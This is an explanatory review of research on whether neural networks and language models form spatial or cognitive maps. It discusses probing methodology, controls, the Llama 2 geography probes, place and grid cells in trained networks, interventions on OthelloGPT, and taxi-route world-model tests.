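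Each Δ is the amount of movement that the model has learned to associate with a token, and ω is a learned scale. Suppose "east" counts as +1, "west" as −1 and the name of an object as 0, and ω is 10 degrees. After "east, east, west", the angle is 10 degrees, the same as after a single "east". Because the angles match, the model can treat the two positions as the same place and retrieve what it observed there earlier. Adding up movements to track position is called path integration, and each sum is a coordinate. Movement in two dimensions needs a second, independent sum.

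The researchers tested the design on walks through a grid. The text alternated between movements and the contents of each cell, without labels to tell them apart. The model had to predict a cell's contents when the walk returned to it. The harder test used walks twice as long as in training, on a grid twice as wide with more empty cells.

| Model | Accuracy under training conditions | Accuracy on the harder test |
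|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding, 1 layer | 46% | 39% |
| Rotary encoding, 4 layers | 82% | 68% |
| MapFormer, 1 layer, one movement sum | 66% | 62% |
| MapFormer, 1 layer, two movement sums | 100% | 99% |

The two MapFormers have nearly the same architecture, but one can represent movement along only one dimension. That model was perfect on a one-dimensional track but failed about a third of the time on the two-dimensional grid. The advantage therefore depends on a code with the right number of dimensions. Extra capacity doesn't explain it, since the four-layer rotary model did worse than the single-layer MapFormer.

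The designers built the summing into the model, which learned what to add during training. Rambaud and colleagues examined the trained model and found that object names produced almost no movement, while opposite directions produced opposite movements. They define a cognitive map as a graph with labelled links, but on this grid their model uses a coordinate code.

A sum is the same whatever the order of its parts. This works for a grid, where going east and then north leads to the same place as going north and then east, but not for a family tree, where someone's mother's father isn't their father's mother. MapFormers can learn structures where order matters by using a more complicated calculation, but they then have to process the steps one at a time, which is slower.

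The benefits for ordinary language were small. Rambaud and colleagues trained a 12-layer version on web text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model is less uncertain about the next token. It scored 18.79, compared with 19.14 for the same kind of model with rotary encoding, and showed no clear improvement on a test of grammar. Built-in coordinates seem to help a great deal only when the problem has a matching geometry.

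### A two-dimensional working memory

Adding up moves isn't enough to find a player's final position in a maze, because a move into a wall leaves the player in place. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, Potapov (2026) trained small transformers to predict the final position from a map drawn in text characters, followed by a series of moves. Some mazes had rivers that carried the player along. None of the test mazes appeared in training.

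Potapov compared a plain transformer with two designs that had extra memory. One had a set of memory cells with no particular arrangement. The other had a two-dimensional canvas that started with the map's characters in their proper rows and columns, and the network updated the whole canvas after each move. Training did not specify what the canvas should contain after the start, so the network could use it in any way that helped, or ignore it.

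| Maze and number of moves | Plain transformer | Unarranged memory | Canvas, output also reads the text | Canvas, output reads only the canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 with keys, 4 moves | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 with keys, 2 moves | 95.1% | 88.6% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 3 × 4 with rivers, 2 moves | 88.1% | 86.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% |

The unarranged memory did worse than no extra memory, although it could fit its training examples perfectly on the 3 × 3 mazes. Potapov therefore attributes the canvas's success to its spatial organisation. That is plausible, but the last two columns suggest that cutting off access to the original text also mattered. When the part of the network that produced the answer could read the text as well as the canvas, the canvas improved accuracy by about 2.5 points on two kinds of maze and not at all on the third. The gains were larger when that part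 had to get everything it needed from the canvas.

Potapov didn't report the same restriction for the unarranged memory. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from arranging the memory in two dimensions and how much from forcing the network to use it. The models also weren't matched in size. Another useful control would be to scramble the canvas by moving every cell to a new row and column, using the same rearrangement for every maze. If spatial arrangement matters, accuracy should fall even though the canvas would hold the same information.

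Even a perfect score wouldn't show that each cell of the canvas still stands for one cell of the maze. Potapov acknowledges this and suggests testing it by probing or changing the cells. The canvas starts as a functional space because the programmer put the map there, but the network may turn it into something else after the first move.

The plain transformer could also reach perfect accuracy on some problems with enough examples. On 4 × 5 mazes with a single move to predict, its accuracy rose from 82.5% with 2,215 examples to 100% with 6,758. Learning from a map written as a string of characters therefore took more examples, but was still possible. Potapov reports no results for the canvas on those single-move problems, so it isn't clear how many examples a spatial memory would have saved.

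## What decoding a map from a network proves

Potapov suggested probing his canvas to find out whether its cells still stood for cells of the maze. Most reports of maps inside networks rest on this kind of evidence, but people often infer too much from it. Even in a network with only two units, decoding position from the activations with a probe does not prove that the network has a spatial representation, and activity that looks like a map when plotted does not prove that the network holds the information in a map's format.

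### Two units in a corridor

Suppose an agent can stand at four positions in a corridor, 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres from the near end. One unit responds to the brightness of a lamp at the far end, and another to the noise of a fan at the near end. Both have thresholds, so at position x their activations are

lamp unit = max(0, x − 1)

fan unit = max(0, 2 − x)

The best linear probe for position turns out to need only the difference between them:

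ŷ = 1.5 + 0.7 × (lamp unit − fan unit)

| True position | Lamp unit | Fan unit | Difference | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.9 |

The usual score for a probe is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true position, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average position. Here the squared errors add up to 0.10 and the squared distances from the average add up to 5, so R² is 0.98.

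Nobody built the lamp unit or the fan unit to represent position. Their activations carry information about position because brightness and noise depend on where the agent is, but the probe, not the network, subtracts one activation from the other. If the agent had a third unit that computed this difference, and used it to decide when to stop walking, there would be a good case for calling that unit's activation a representation of position. A probe on the lamp and fan units would score 0.98 with or without the third unit.

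A score on the data used for fitting also overstates the probe's accuracy. Suppose a researcher leaves out position 3 and fits a constant and a separate weight for each of the two units. With three numbers to choose and only three examples, the formula ŷ = 2 − fan unit fits perfectly. At position 3 it predicts 2, which is wrong by a metre. The largest Llama 2 model has 8,192 activations per token, so a probe could likewise fit about 8,000 places perfectly and still fail on new ones.

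That is why researchers score probes on examples left out of the fitting, or held-out data. They also discourage large weights. In ridge regression, the method that *Language Models Represent Space and Time* uses, the probe minimises

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σw²

The number λ sets the penalty on the weights w. If each row of a matrix A holds the activations for one place, and Y holds the latitudes and longitudes, the best weights are

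W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix.

A probe's test accuracy depends on which examples the researcher holds out. The corridor probe is exactly right at 1.5 metres, a position it wasn't trained on, because that lies between positions it was trained on. At 10 metres, which is outside the training range, it predicts 7.8.

### Scrambled labels and untrained networks

Even a good held-out score doesn't show how much the network contributed. One check is a control task, which keeps the same activations and the same kind of probe but replaces the labels with ones the network can't have represented. In the corridor, there are 24 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 3 to the four positions. If the probe can weight the two units separately, its R² on the data it was fitted to averages 0.67 over all 24. The baseline for the real score of 0.98 is therefore 0.67, not zero. On held-out places,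 no probe can predict random labels, so a good score there would point to a leak, such as the same place appearing in both the training and held-out sets under two names.

The other common check is to fit the probe to a copy of the network with its initial random weights. The copy has the same wiring and receives the same input but has learned nothing, so any position information decoded from it must come from the input and the wiring. This check can weaken the evidence that a network learned a map, as it did for the floor plans that Wijmans and colleagues decoded from agents with a depth camera.

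### Latitude and longitude in Llama 2

The best-known map decoded from a language model dates from 2023, several generations of models ago. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world, leaving out obscure ones. They ran each name through the Llama 2 models, recorded the activations at its last token, and fitted a probe for latitude and longitude. They did the same for 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. These are the R² scores on held-out places:

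| Places | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-70b | Llama-2-70b, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

The nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 units, did hardly any better than the linear one, so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent location linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode it. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They changed little when the prompt asked where a place was, but fell noticeably when ten random tokens came before the place's name.

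An R² of 0.911 still leaves a typical error of about 30% of the places' overall spread (the square root of 1 − 0.911). That is accurate enough to draw a recognisable world map, but not to tell reliably which of two neighbouring towns lies further north.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the most serious objection themselves. Suppose the model has one feature for each country, active only for places in that country. A probe could give the French feature a weight of 47, roughly the latitude of central France, and weight every other country's feature by that country's latitude. It would then put both Paris and Marseille at 47 degrees north, when they are at about 49 and 43. Those errors are small on a world scale, so the probe would still score well. But the model would represent only which country each place is in, and the geometry would come from the labels the researcher used to train the probe.

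To test this, they held out one whole country at a time. They measured the share of places whose predicted positions fell closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction did. Random guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better.

| Places, and what they held out | Llama-2-70b, ordinary held-out places | Llama-2-70b, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|
| World, one country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
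| United States, one state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City, one borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |

The probe tended to put a country left out of its training data in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the spatial features and that the probe had memorised how to convert them into degrees of latitude and longitude. They conceded that a hierarchy of features for which region a place belongs to could also explain the result. If the model had a feature for southern Europe, for example, the probe would put Portugal somewhere near Spain and Italy, even if it had not been trained on any Portuguese towns.

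That assessment seems fair for countries and states. For New York, 0.433 is so close to chance that it gives little sign of a city map beyond which borough a place is in. Another useful control would be to move each country, with all its towns, to a random spot on the globe and refit the probe. Features that encode only a place's country would fit the scrambled globe about as well as the real one, so the new score would show how much of the 0.911 requires no real geography.

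The grid models that Baumgartner and colleagues trained in 2025 couldn't have relied on remembered facts about countries, since every grid had new place names. But a similar objection still applies, because on a 4 × 4 grid a probe could recover the north coordinate perfectly from four separate features for "in row 1", "in row 2" and so on. Holding out a whole row when training the probe would help to distinguish these features from a single north coordinate, since the probe can't learn the right weight for a row feature that is never active in its training data.

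### Place cells in networks that recognise objects

Language models at least learn from text that describes the world's layout. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for spatial information in networks trained only to name the objects in photographs.

Researchers built a virtual laboratory room and marked out a square area with 289 positions. At each position a camera took 24 pictures, one every 15 degrees, for a total of 6,936. The researchers passed each picture through a network and recorded the activations. They then tested whether linear probes could use the activations to predict the camera's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall on views held out from training.

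The probes did well at all three, even when the researchers fitted them on only 30% of the positions. They beat random guessing and always guessing the middle, two baselines that ignore the picture. This held for several network designs, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which scan an image with small local filters, and a vision transformer, which has few built-in assumptions about which parts of an image are neighbours.

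It also held for untrained copies with random weights, although the trained VGG-16 did better than the untrained one. This is probably because the view changes gradually as the camera moves, and random weights preserve these gradual changes, so nearby positions still produce similar activations. A probe with thousands of activations to choose from can then find a combination that tracks position. A probe fitted directly to the pixels would be a sensible baseline, since even a photograph of a room carries information about where the photographer stood without having a cognitive map.

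Luo and colleagues then classified individual units by criteria that neuroscientists use for brain cells. Many units qualified as place cells. Others qualified as head-direction cells, which respond to the direction an animal is facing, or as border cells, which respond near walls. Most units had mixed responses, and many were tuned to both place and direction.

Finally, Luo and colleagues removed the units that scored highest as spatial cells and fitted new probes to the remaining ones. The new probes did almost as well as the original ones, and removing the same number of units at random had about the same effect. Removing the units that the original probes had weighted most heavily reduced performance more, but the remaining activations still allowed some decoding. The researchers concluded that spatial cell types may be an inevitable by-product of complex networks and unnecessary for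 spatial cognition.

The word "superfluous" is too strong, because the researchers fitted a new probe after each removal. In the corridor, after the lamp unit is deleted, a new probe fitted to the fan unit alone gives an R² of 0.89, while the old probe gives 0.49. So the experiment shows that the remaining units contain enough information for a new probe to work. A system that already depended on the deleted units might do much worse.

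### The reviews and the authors' reply

In the assessment published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, the journal eLife judged the findings important but the evidence for the conclusion incomplete. In their published reports, the three reviewers disagreed mainly with the paper's claims about brains.

One reviewer suspected that the virtual room made the task easy because its walls had distinctive features that differed from view to view. The same reviewer pointed out that place and head-direction cells in rodents keep working in the dark, when a network that depends on images would have no useful input. Another asked about grid cells, a well-known type of spatial cell that the analysis had left out.

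The third reviewer was the most critical. When experimenters move a prominent landmark, a rat's head-direction cells all shift together, including cells for directions that face away from the landmark. Units that each respond to some visual feature wouldn't do that. The network's apparent border cells seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, whereas many real border cells don't depend on the animal's heading. Place-like units without a preferred direction would have been the most convincing, but they were a small minority. The reviewer also argued that researchers who propose a null model have to show that real cells are no better than it, and Luo and colleagues had not done so. Testing whether spatial units matter would require a network that navigates, so that removing units could affect its behaviour.

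Luo and colleagues replied that they had meant the networks as a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, and that anyone claiming a special role for a cell type should first rule out that hypothesis. They defended linear probes as standard practice in neuroscience and promised to vary the room and blur the images to resemble rodent vision. In December 2025, eLife still listed *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* as not revised.

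The reviewers were right that the paper provides little evidence about rats. Its null hypothesis is a bigger problem for claims about artificial networks, because researchers often have only decoding and tuning as evidence. For example, *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025) reports that 22.9% of the units in a trained navigator responded to the same region across different environments, 6.4% responded next to a landmark, and 65.8% combined place with landmark position. These figures are hard to interpret without the same counts from an untrained copy, because mixed responses were also common in networks that had never navigated.

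Place-like responses can arise from quite simple causes. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained a model to extract slowly changing features from a simulated animal's visual input. Depending only on how the animal moved, the model developed place cells, head-direction cells or cells tuned to a particular view. In large environments, real place cells often fire in several patches of different shapes and sizes. Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak (2025), in *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities*, reproduced the statistics of these patches by generating a random, smooth surface over the floor and letting the cell fire wherever the surface rose above a threshold. The fact that a unit is active in a particular patch of the floor is therefore weak evidence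 of what the unit is for, though none of this means that place cells are useless to the animal.

### Grid-like units and the choice of target

Grid cells seem less likely to arise by accident. They lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and each one fires when the animal is at any of many spots that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Cells in the same group, called a module, have the same lattice shifted by different amounts, and lattice spacing differs between modules. Many neuroscientists think grid cells carry out path integration.

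In 2018, two groups reported grid-like activity in trained networks. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to track their position from their movements and found units with grid-like or striped activity, though the grids were often square. Banino and colleagues trained a larger system to navigate and found somewhat grid-like units in one layer. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, found it striking that a computer model had "ended up with the grid pattern we know from biology", according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*. Other researchers later questioned whether Banino's units were any more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

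Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete made a broader criticism in 2022, in what became known as the "no free lunch" paper. They trained many networks on path integration and varied the format in which the networks had to output position. Almost all the networks learned to encode position, but few developed anything like grid cells (Trafton, 2022, *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain*). Networks trained to output ordinary coordinates, polar coordinates or simple bell-shaped place cells developed none. Grid-like units appeared only with a specially tuned target, in which each simulated place cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression.

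A little mathematics explains why the ring matters. Subtract a wide bell curve from a narrow one with the same total volume, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be their widths. The strength of waves with frequency k in the resulting target is

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

For a single bell curve, the strength is greatest at k = 0 and falls steadily. For the difference it is zero at k = 0 and peaks where

k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

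With widths of 10 and 20 cm, the peak corresponds to a wavelength of about 65 cm. A network trained on this target does best when its units represent waves of roughly that length. If activations can't be negative, the best arrangement combines three sets of waves at 60 degrees to one another, which makes a triangular lattice. The researcher's choice of widths therefore more or less determines the spacing of the grid.

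Sorscher and colleagues, who had used such targets, published a reply, and Schaeffer's side answered with two more papers. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for tuning is fatal, because the brain might use those settings. They are more troubled by the ring of suppression, since plain bell curves fit real place cells better. They also note that training on such targets without path integration produces two groups of lattices rotated 30 degrees from each other, which nobody sees in animals, but that adding path integration aligns them.

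Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an efficient code for position that also makes path integration easy. Several other sets of constraints lead to grids, including one from Schaeffer and colleagues that produced multiple modules, so the lattice is less of an oddity than the 2022 results suggested. But one of the review's referees noted that modellers have often tried to discover what grid cells are for while adjusting the settings until grid cells appeared. Either aim is reasonable, but pursuing both at once makes it too easy to confirm the expected function. Dorrell and Whittington also agreed with the referees that their review had overstated the experimental support for path integration.

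The number of grid cells in a network also depends on the threshold the researcher uses to count them. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units to predict what a simulated animal would sense next, without giving it any coordinates or place-cell targets. They rated each unit by how closely its activity matched a triangular lattice. The network had 58 grid-like units at a threshold of 0.3 and 542 at a threshold of 0.1. When they dropped the rule that each unit must either excite or inhibit all the units it connects to, only 3 units passed the 0.3 threshold. Place-like units appeared under nearly all settings, as the results from object recognition would suggest.

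### A map that a linear probe can't read

Grid cells also show the opposite danger, that a probe can miss a good coordinate code. In a corridor with positions 0 to 11, for example, one module might have three cells and repeat every 3 metres, while another has four cells and repeats every 4 metres. At each position, one cell in each module is active, given by the remainder after dividing the position by 3 or 4. Position 7 activates cell 1 in the smaller module and cell 3 in the larger one.

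Each of the 12 positions has a different pair of active cells, so seven cells are enough to identify every position exactly. Path integration is also simple, because a step forward shifts the active cell in each module by one. Yet the best linear probe for position on the seven cells has an R² of only 0.16, because no single cell indicates whether the agent is near the start or the end of the corridor.

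A nonlinear probe could read this code perfectly by learning what each pair of cells means. But a probe that can learn arbitrary pairings can also read position from many codes that would be hard for the network itself to use. A probe's success is therefore weaker evidence about the network when the probe can do more computation. The close match between linear and nonlinear probes on Llama 2 suggests that the linear probe wasn't missing much that a moderately stronger one could find.

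### What a decoded map establishes

If a probe works on regions left out of the fitting, and does much better than the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on a scrambled map, then training must have put information about layout into the activations. If the probe is linear, the information is also easy to access, because every unit in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum of the activations and could compute the same one as the probe. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the probe shows that the rest of the network could make this inference with little computation, but not whether it does.

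Decoding a map from a network proves little about the format of the network's representations. Suppose a network has one unit for each of three towns, A, B and C, and each unit is active only when its town comes up. A probe with weights of 0, 3 and 3 on these units gives each town's distance east of A, and weights of 0, 0 and 4 give its distance north. The probe locates every town perfectly, but the coordinates are in its weights, and the network contains only three unrelated labels. Leaving a town out of the probe's training data exposes this, because training can't determine the weight for a unit that was never active. But if the network had many towns, and each town also slightly activated its neighbours' units, the probe could place most left-out towns roughly where they belong. A cognitive graph in which linked places share some activity would therefore pass this test without having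 any coordinates.

The same doubt applies to real place cells. *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* argues that they may signal only that the animal recognises where it is, such as by the door, without indicating that the door is next to the window. If someone moves the door without the animal noticing, a cell's preferred location moves with it.

Decoding can also help a little to distinguish a linear coordinate code from a graph. In a linear coordinate code, a move of 3 km east changes the activations in the same way wherever it starts, so a probe fitted in one region should work in another without adjustment. A graph needn't have that regularity. The probe of Llama 2 generalized only in part, since it tended to get the direction right but the position wrong for countries left out of the fitting.

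## How to test whether a network uses its map

A map decoded from a network may not guide the network's behaviour, and a network may have information about layout even if nobody can find a map in it. People often assume otherwise in both cases. Research on a network that plays a board game shows how to test these assumptions.

### Editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next move.

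The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. When the researchers left out every training game with one particular opening move, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised games. A small nonlinear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this board. They adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They repeated the adjustment in every later layer, because a later layer could otherwise use the unedited board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper, on which several layers build up the board while others already use it.

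If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top ten predictions and counted the wrong moves and the missing ones. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06. Those boards had never appeared in the training data, so the network must have computed the moves from the edited information.

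There are several ways to intervene on a network like this one:

- **Ablation** deletes some activations or replaces them with average values. If the predictions get worse in the expected way, the network was using something in those activations. If nothing changes, the network may have the same information elsewhere.
- **Activation patching**, the method in the Eiffel Tower example, could use two games that end with different boards. A researcher would copy the activations at a middle layer from the first game into the second and see whether the network predicts moves that are legal in the first. The choice of layer matters. Copying everything from the final layer would always transfer the answer, even in a network with no board.
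- **Steering** pushes the activations in a chosen direction:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the original activations, d is a direction that supposedly represents some fact, such as the colour of one disc, and α sets how far we move the activations along d. This tests a more specific claim than ablation, because the network passes only if it responds as if that one fact had changed.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues found that linear probes did badly, with error rates never below 20%. They concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

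But they had asked the probe for the wrong variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network codes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is:

| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
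|---|---|---|
| Black disc | mine (m = 1) | yours (m = −1) |
| White disc | yours (m = −1) | mine (m = 1) |

Suppose m is 1 if an Othello disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and t is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so its best fit over the four combinations is to predict 0 every time. When Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, it reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" or "empty".

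Researchers could then edit the network's board by simple steering. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more complicated method. Erasing a disc left an average of only 0.02.

A researcher with only the first linear probe could easily have concluded that the network barely tracked the board. The same mistake could happen with an agent that represents places as ahead of it or to its right. Converting those positions to north and east means multiplying them by the sine and cosine of the agent's heading, so a linear probe for compass directions could miss a good representation of the layout.

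### A bag of heuristics

The edits show that the network uses the board's contents, but they provide little evidence about how it represents them. The probe reads the 64 squares separately, and the researcher arranges them in a grid. Li and colleagues plotted the probe's weights for each square and found a rough grid, but an untrained network produced a jumbled version of the same grid.

To find legal moves, a network needs to know which squares lie in a line. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report, suggests that OthelloGPT learned the lines case by case. The report counts 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the network's later layers, individual neurons (units) detected about 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Each neuron covered patterns for one square.

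The network also seemed to compute each disc's owner from local rules. For instance, if someone had just played A4, and B4 and C4 were both occupied, it shifted its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Such rules sometimes gave the wrong owner, which later layers then had to correct.

Ablation showed that the pattern neurons mattered, though each had little effect by itself. Deleting one in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. Deleting one in the last layer raised the matching move's probability by 15%. The report suggests that last-layer neurons lower the probabilities of legal moves so that all are about equally likely, as they were in the training games.

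Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that late in a game the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably uses the board along with some shortcuts.

Readers of the report replied that an eight-layer network can't replay 60 moves one after another, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. An ordinary program for checking moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local rules if it ran all its checks at once. That seems right, so a bag of heuristics can still count as a model of the board, and finding one doesn't refute the earlier result. But the heuristics are evidence about the model's format. A functional space would let one rule, such as "look along the row", work anywhere on the board. This network seems to have separate detectors for separate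 squares, which is closer to a long list of which squares line up. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since used decision trees to automate the search for such detectors.

### Readable boards that resist editing

The decoding result has held up well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reports that all of them learned the board's layout, with similar features. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the original network with a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. It concludes that the evidence for a learned board is strongest when the probe labels discs "mine" and "yours".

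The editing result depends much more on the game. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same kind of network on Othello and on simpler variants. In some variants a player could place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and in some the discs never flipped.

One way of changing a disc was to steer along a linear probe. The other was to overwrite one layer completely with the output of an "inverse map", a small network fitted to turn a board into the corresponding activations. In the table, a decoding score of 1 means the probe makes no errors, and 0 means it does no better than guessing each square's most common state. An editing score of +1 means the predictions match the edited board, and −1 means they still match the original.

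| Rules | Decoding from the moves alone | Decoding from the network | Editing by steering | Editing by inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Easy placement, with flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Easy placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The board in the last row is the hardest to edit, even though it is the easiest to decode. Without flips, the standard placement rule produces the same checkerboard in every game, and only the order in which the squares are filled changes. Because each square always gets the same colour, the network never needs to represent colour separately from position, and a probe can decode the board perfectly even from an untrained copy of the network.

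In easy placement without flips, by contrast, the legal moves do depend on colour. The first edits failed, but when the researchers fitted the inverse map to a single point in the game, its score rose to +0.86. The network was using colour information that the first edits had failed to control. A failed edit is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one.

*MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the steering experiment in networks that had learned several sets of rules. Brodjian and colleagues report that the networks largely shared one representation of the board, and that a probe fitted under one set of rules could be used to edit that representation under another.

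Brodjian and colleagues also built a world closer to navigation, in which two discs drift across a flat area. A network receives only a 128-pixel strip, like a view from ground level, and predicts the next strip. A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities well (R² of 0.87), but steering along it didn't move the discs in the predicted strip (−0.10). Steering with the inverse map did (+0.59). The researchers think the network shifts its recent views and gradually sharpens a picture of the next one, without computing where the discs are on the ground. If so, the probe found coordinates that the network didn't use.

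The researchers then changed the task so that each view came from a new viewpoint that the network couldn't know in advance. In an 8-pixel version, this raised the steering score for positions from +0.21 to +0.55, meaning that positions became easier to control. Because the network now had to prepare for views from anywhere, this result fits the idea that networks form maps when the training task requires them.

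### Switching passages on and off

For all these edits, a researcher had to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder requires fewer assumptions. It is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher works out afterwards what the features stand for.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, used this method on two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, that solved mazes of up to 7 × 7 cells. Each network received a maze as a list of connections between cells, each followed by a semicolon, and had to write out the path. Stan solved 96.6% of the mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

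In both Terry and Stan, the first layer combined information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that followed. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan had two, one specific to the connection and one that appeared at semicolons generally. Spies and colleagues think Stan's second feature explains why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes had failed, since editing along a probe's direction would have disturbed the general feature too.

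One study used activation patching to check where the network's features for maze connections came from. It replaced the output of one part of the first layer with that part's average output on mazes that lacked a given connection, and the feature for that connection weakened as expected.

The researchers opened a passage that wasn't in the maze by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed, and closed one by setting its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the altered maze. Opening passages generally worked better than closing them. The researchers suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a passage exists than on the absence of such signs. The text still listed a closed passage, so a network might also have recovered it from there.

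For Stan, the contrast between opening and closing passages is mostly an artefact of the test mazes. Opening a passage worked in 35% of cases and closing one never worked, but the mazes used to test closing had more connections than Stan had seen in training, and it couldn't solve them even without the intervention. Oddly, Stan could sometimes handle an extra connection when the researchers added it to the activations, but not when they added it to the text.

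These features make up a cognitive graph, with each feature representing a link between two cells. The edits show that the links guide the path, but they don't rule out that the networks also had coordinates. A graph was also the easiest representation to build, because the networks were given the mazes as lists of links.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Other researchers have tested networks by checking whether their behaviour fits any single map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned New York taxi journeys into lists of compass directions and trained language models on them. Each list began with the names of the start and destination. The real street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links.

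The models almost always chose a legal next turn, but this is an easy test. In a hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and may use any column that isn't full. A program that chose columns at random, without tracking the board, would move legally in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues took two better tests from automata theory, which studies systems with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two different states of such a system in its simplest form, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

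Suppose the roads around the three towns follow the lines of the grid. One taxi drives 3 km east and then 4 km north, and another drives 4 km north and then 3 km east. Both reach town C, so the same turns should be legal for both from there. The *compression* test checks whether a model treats two such routes alike.

The *distinction* test compares routes that end in different places. Suppose one taxi is 1 km north and 1 km east of A, and another is 2 km north and 1 km east. Both can drive in any direction, so they have the same legal next moves. But three moves north are legal for the first taxi and take the second off the grid. The test's recall score measures how many of these distinguishing sequences the model gets right.

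The researchers also forced detours, occasionally replacing the model's choice with the legal turn that it ranked lowest:

| Training routes | Intersection decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% |
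| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The models trained on shortest paths had a good probe score and produced excellent routes, but they failed after a few detours. The model trained on random walks handled detours far better, though only 51% of its routes were valid when the researchers forced 75% of the turns.

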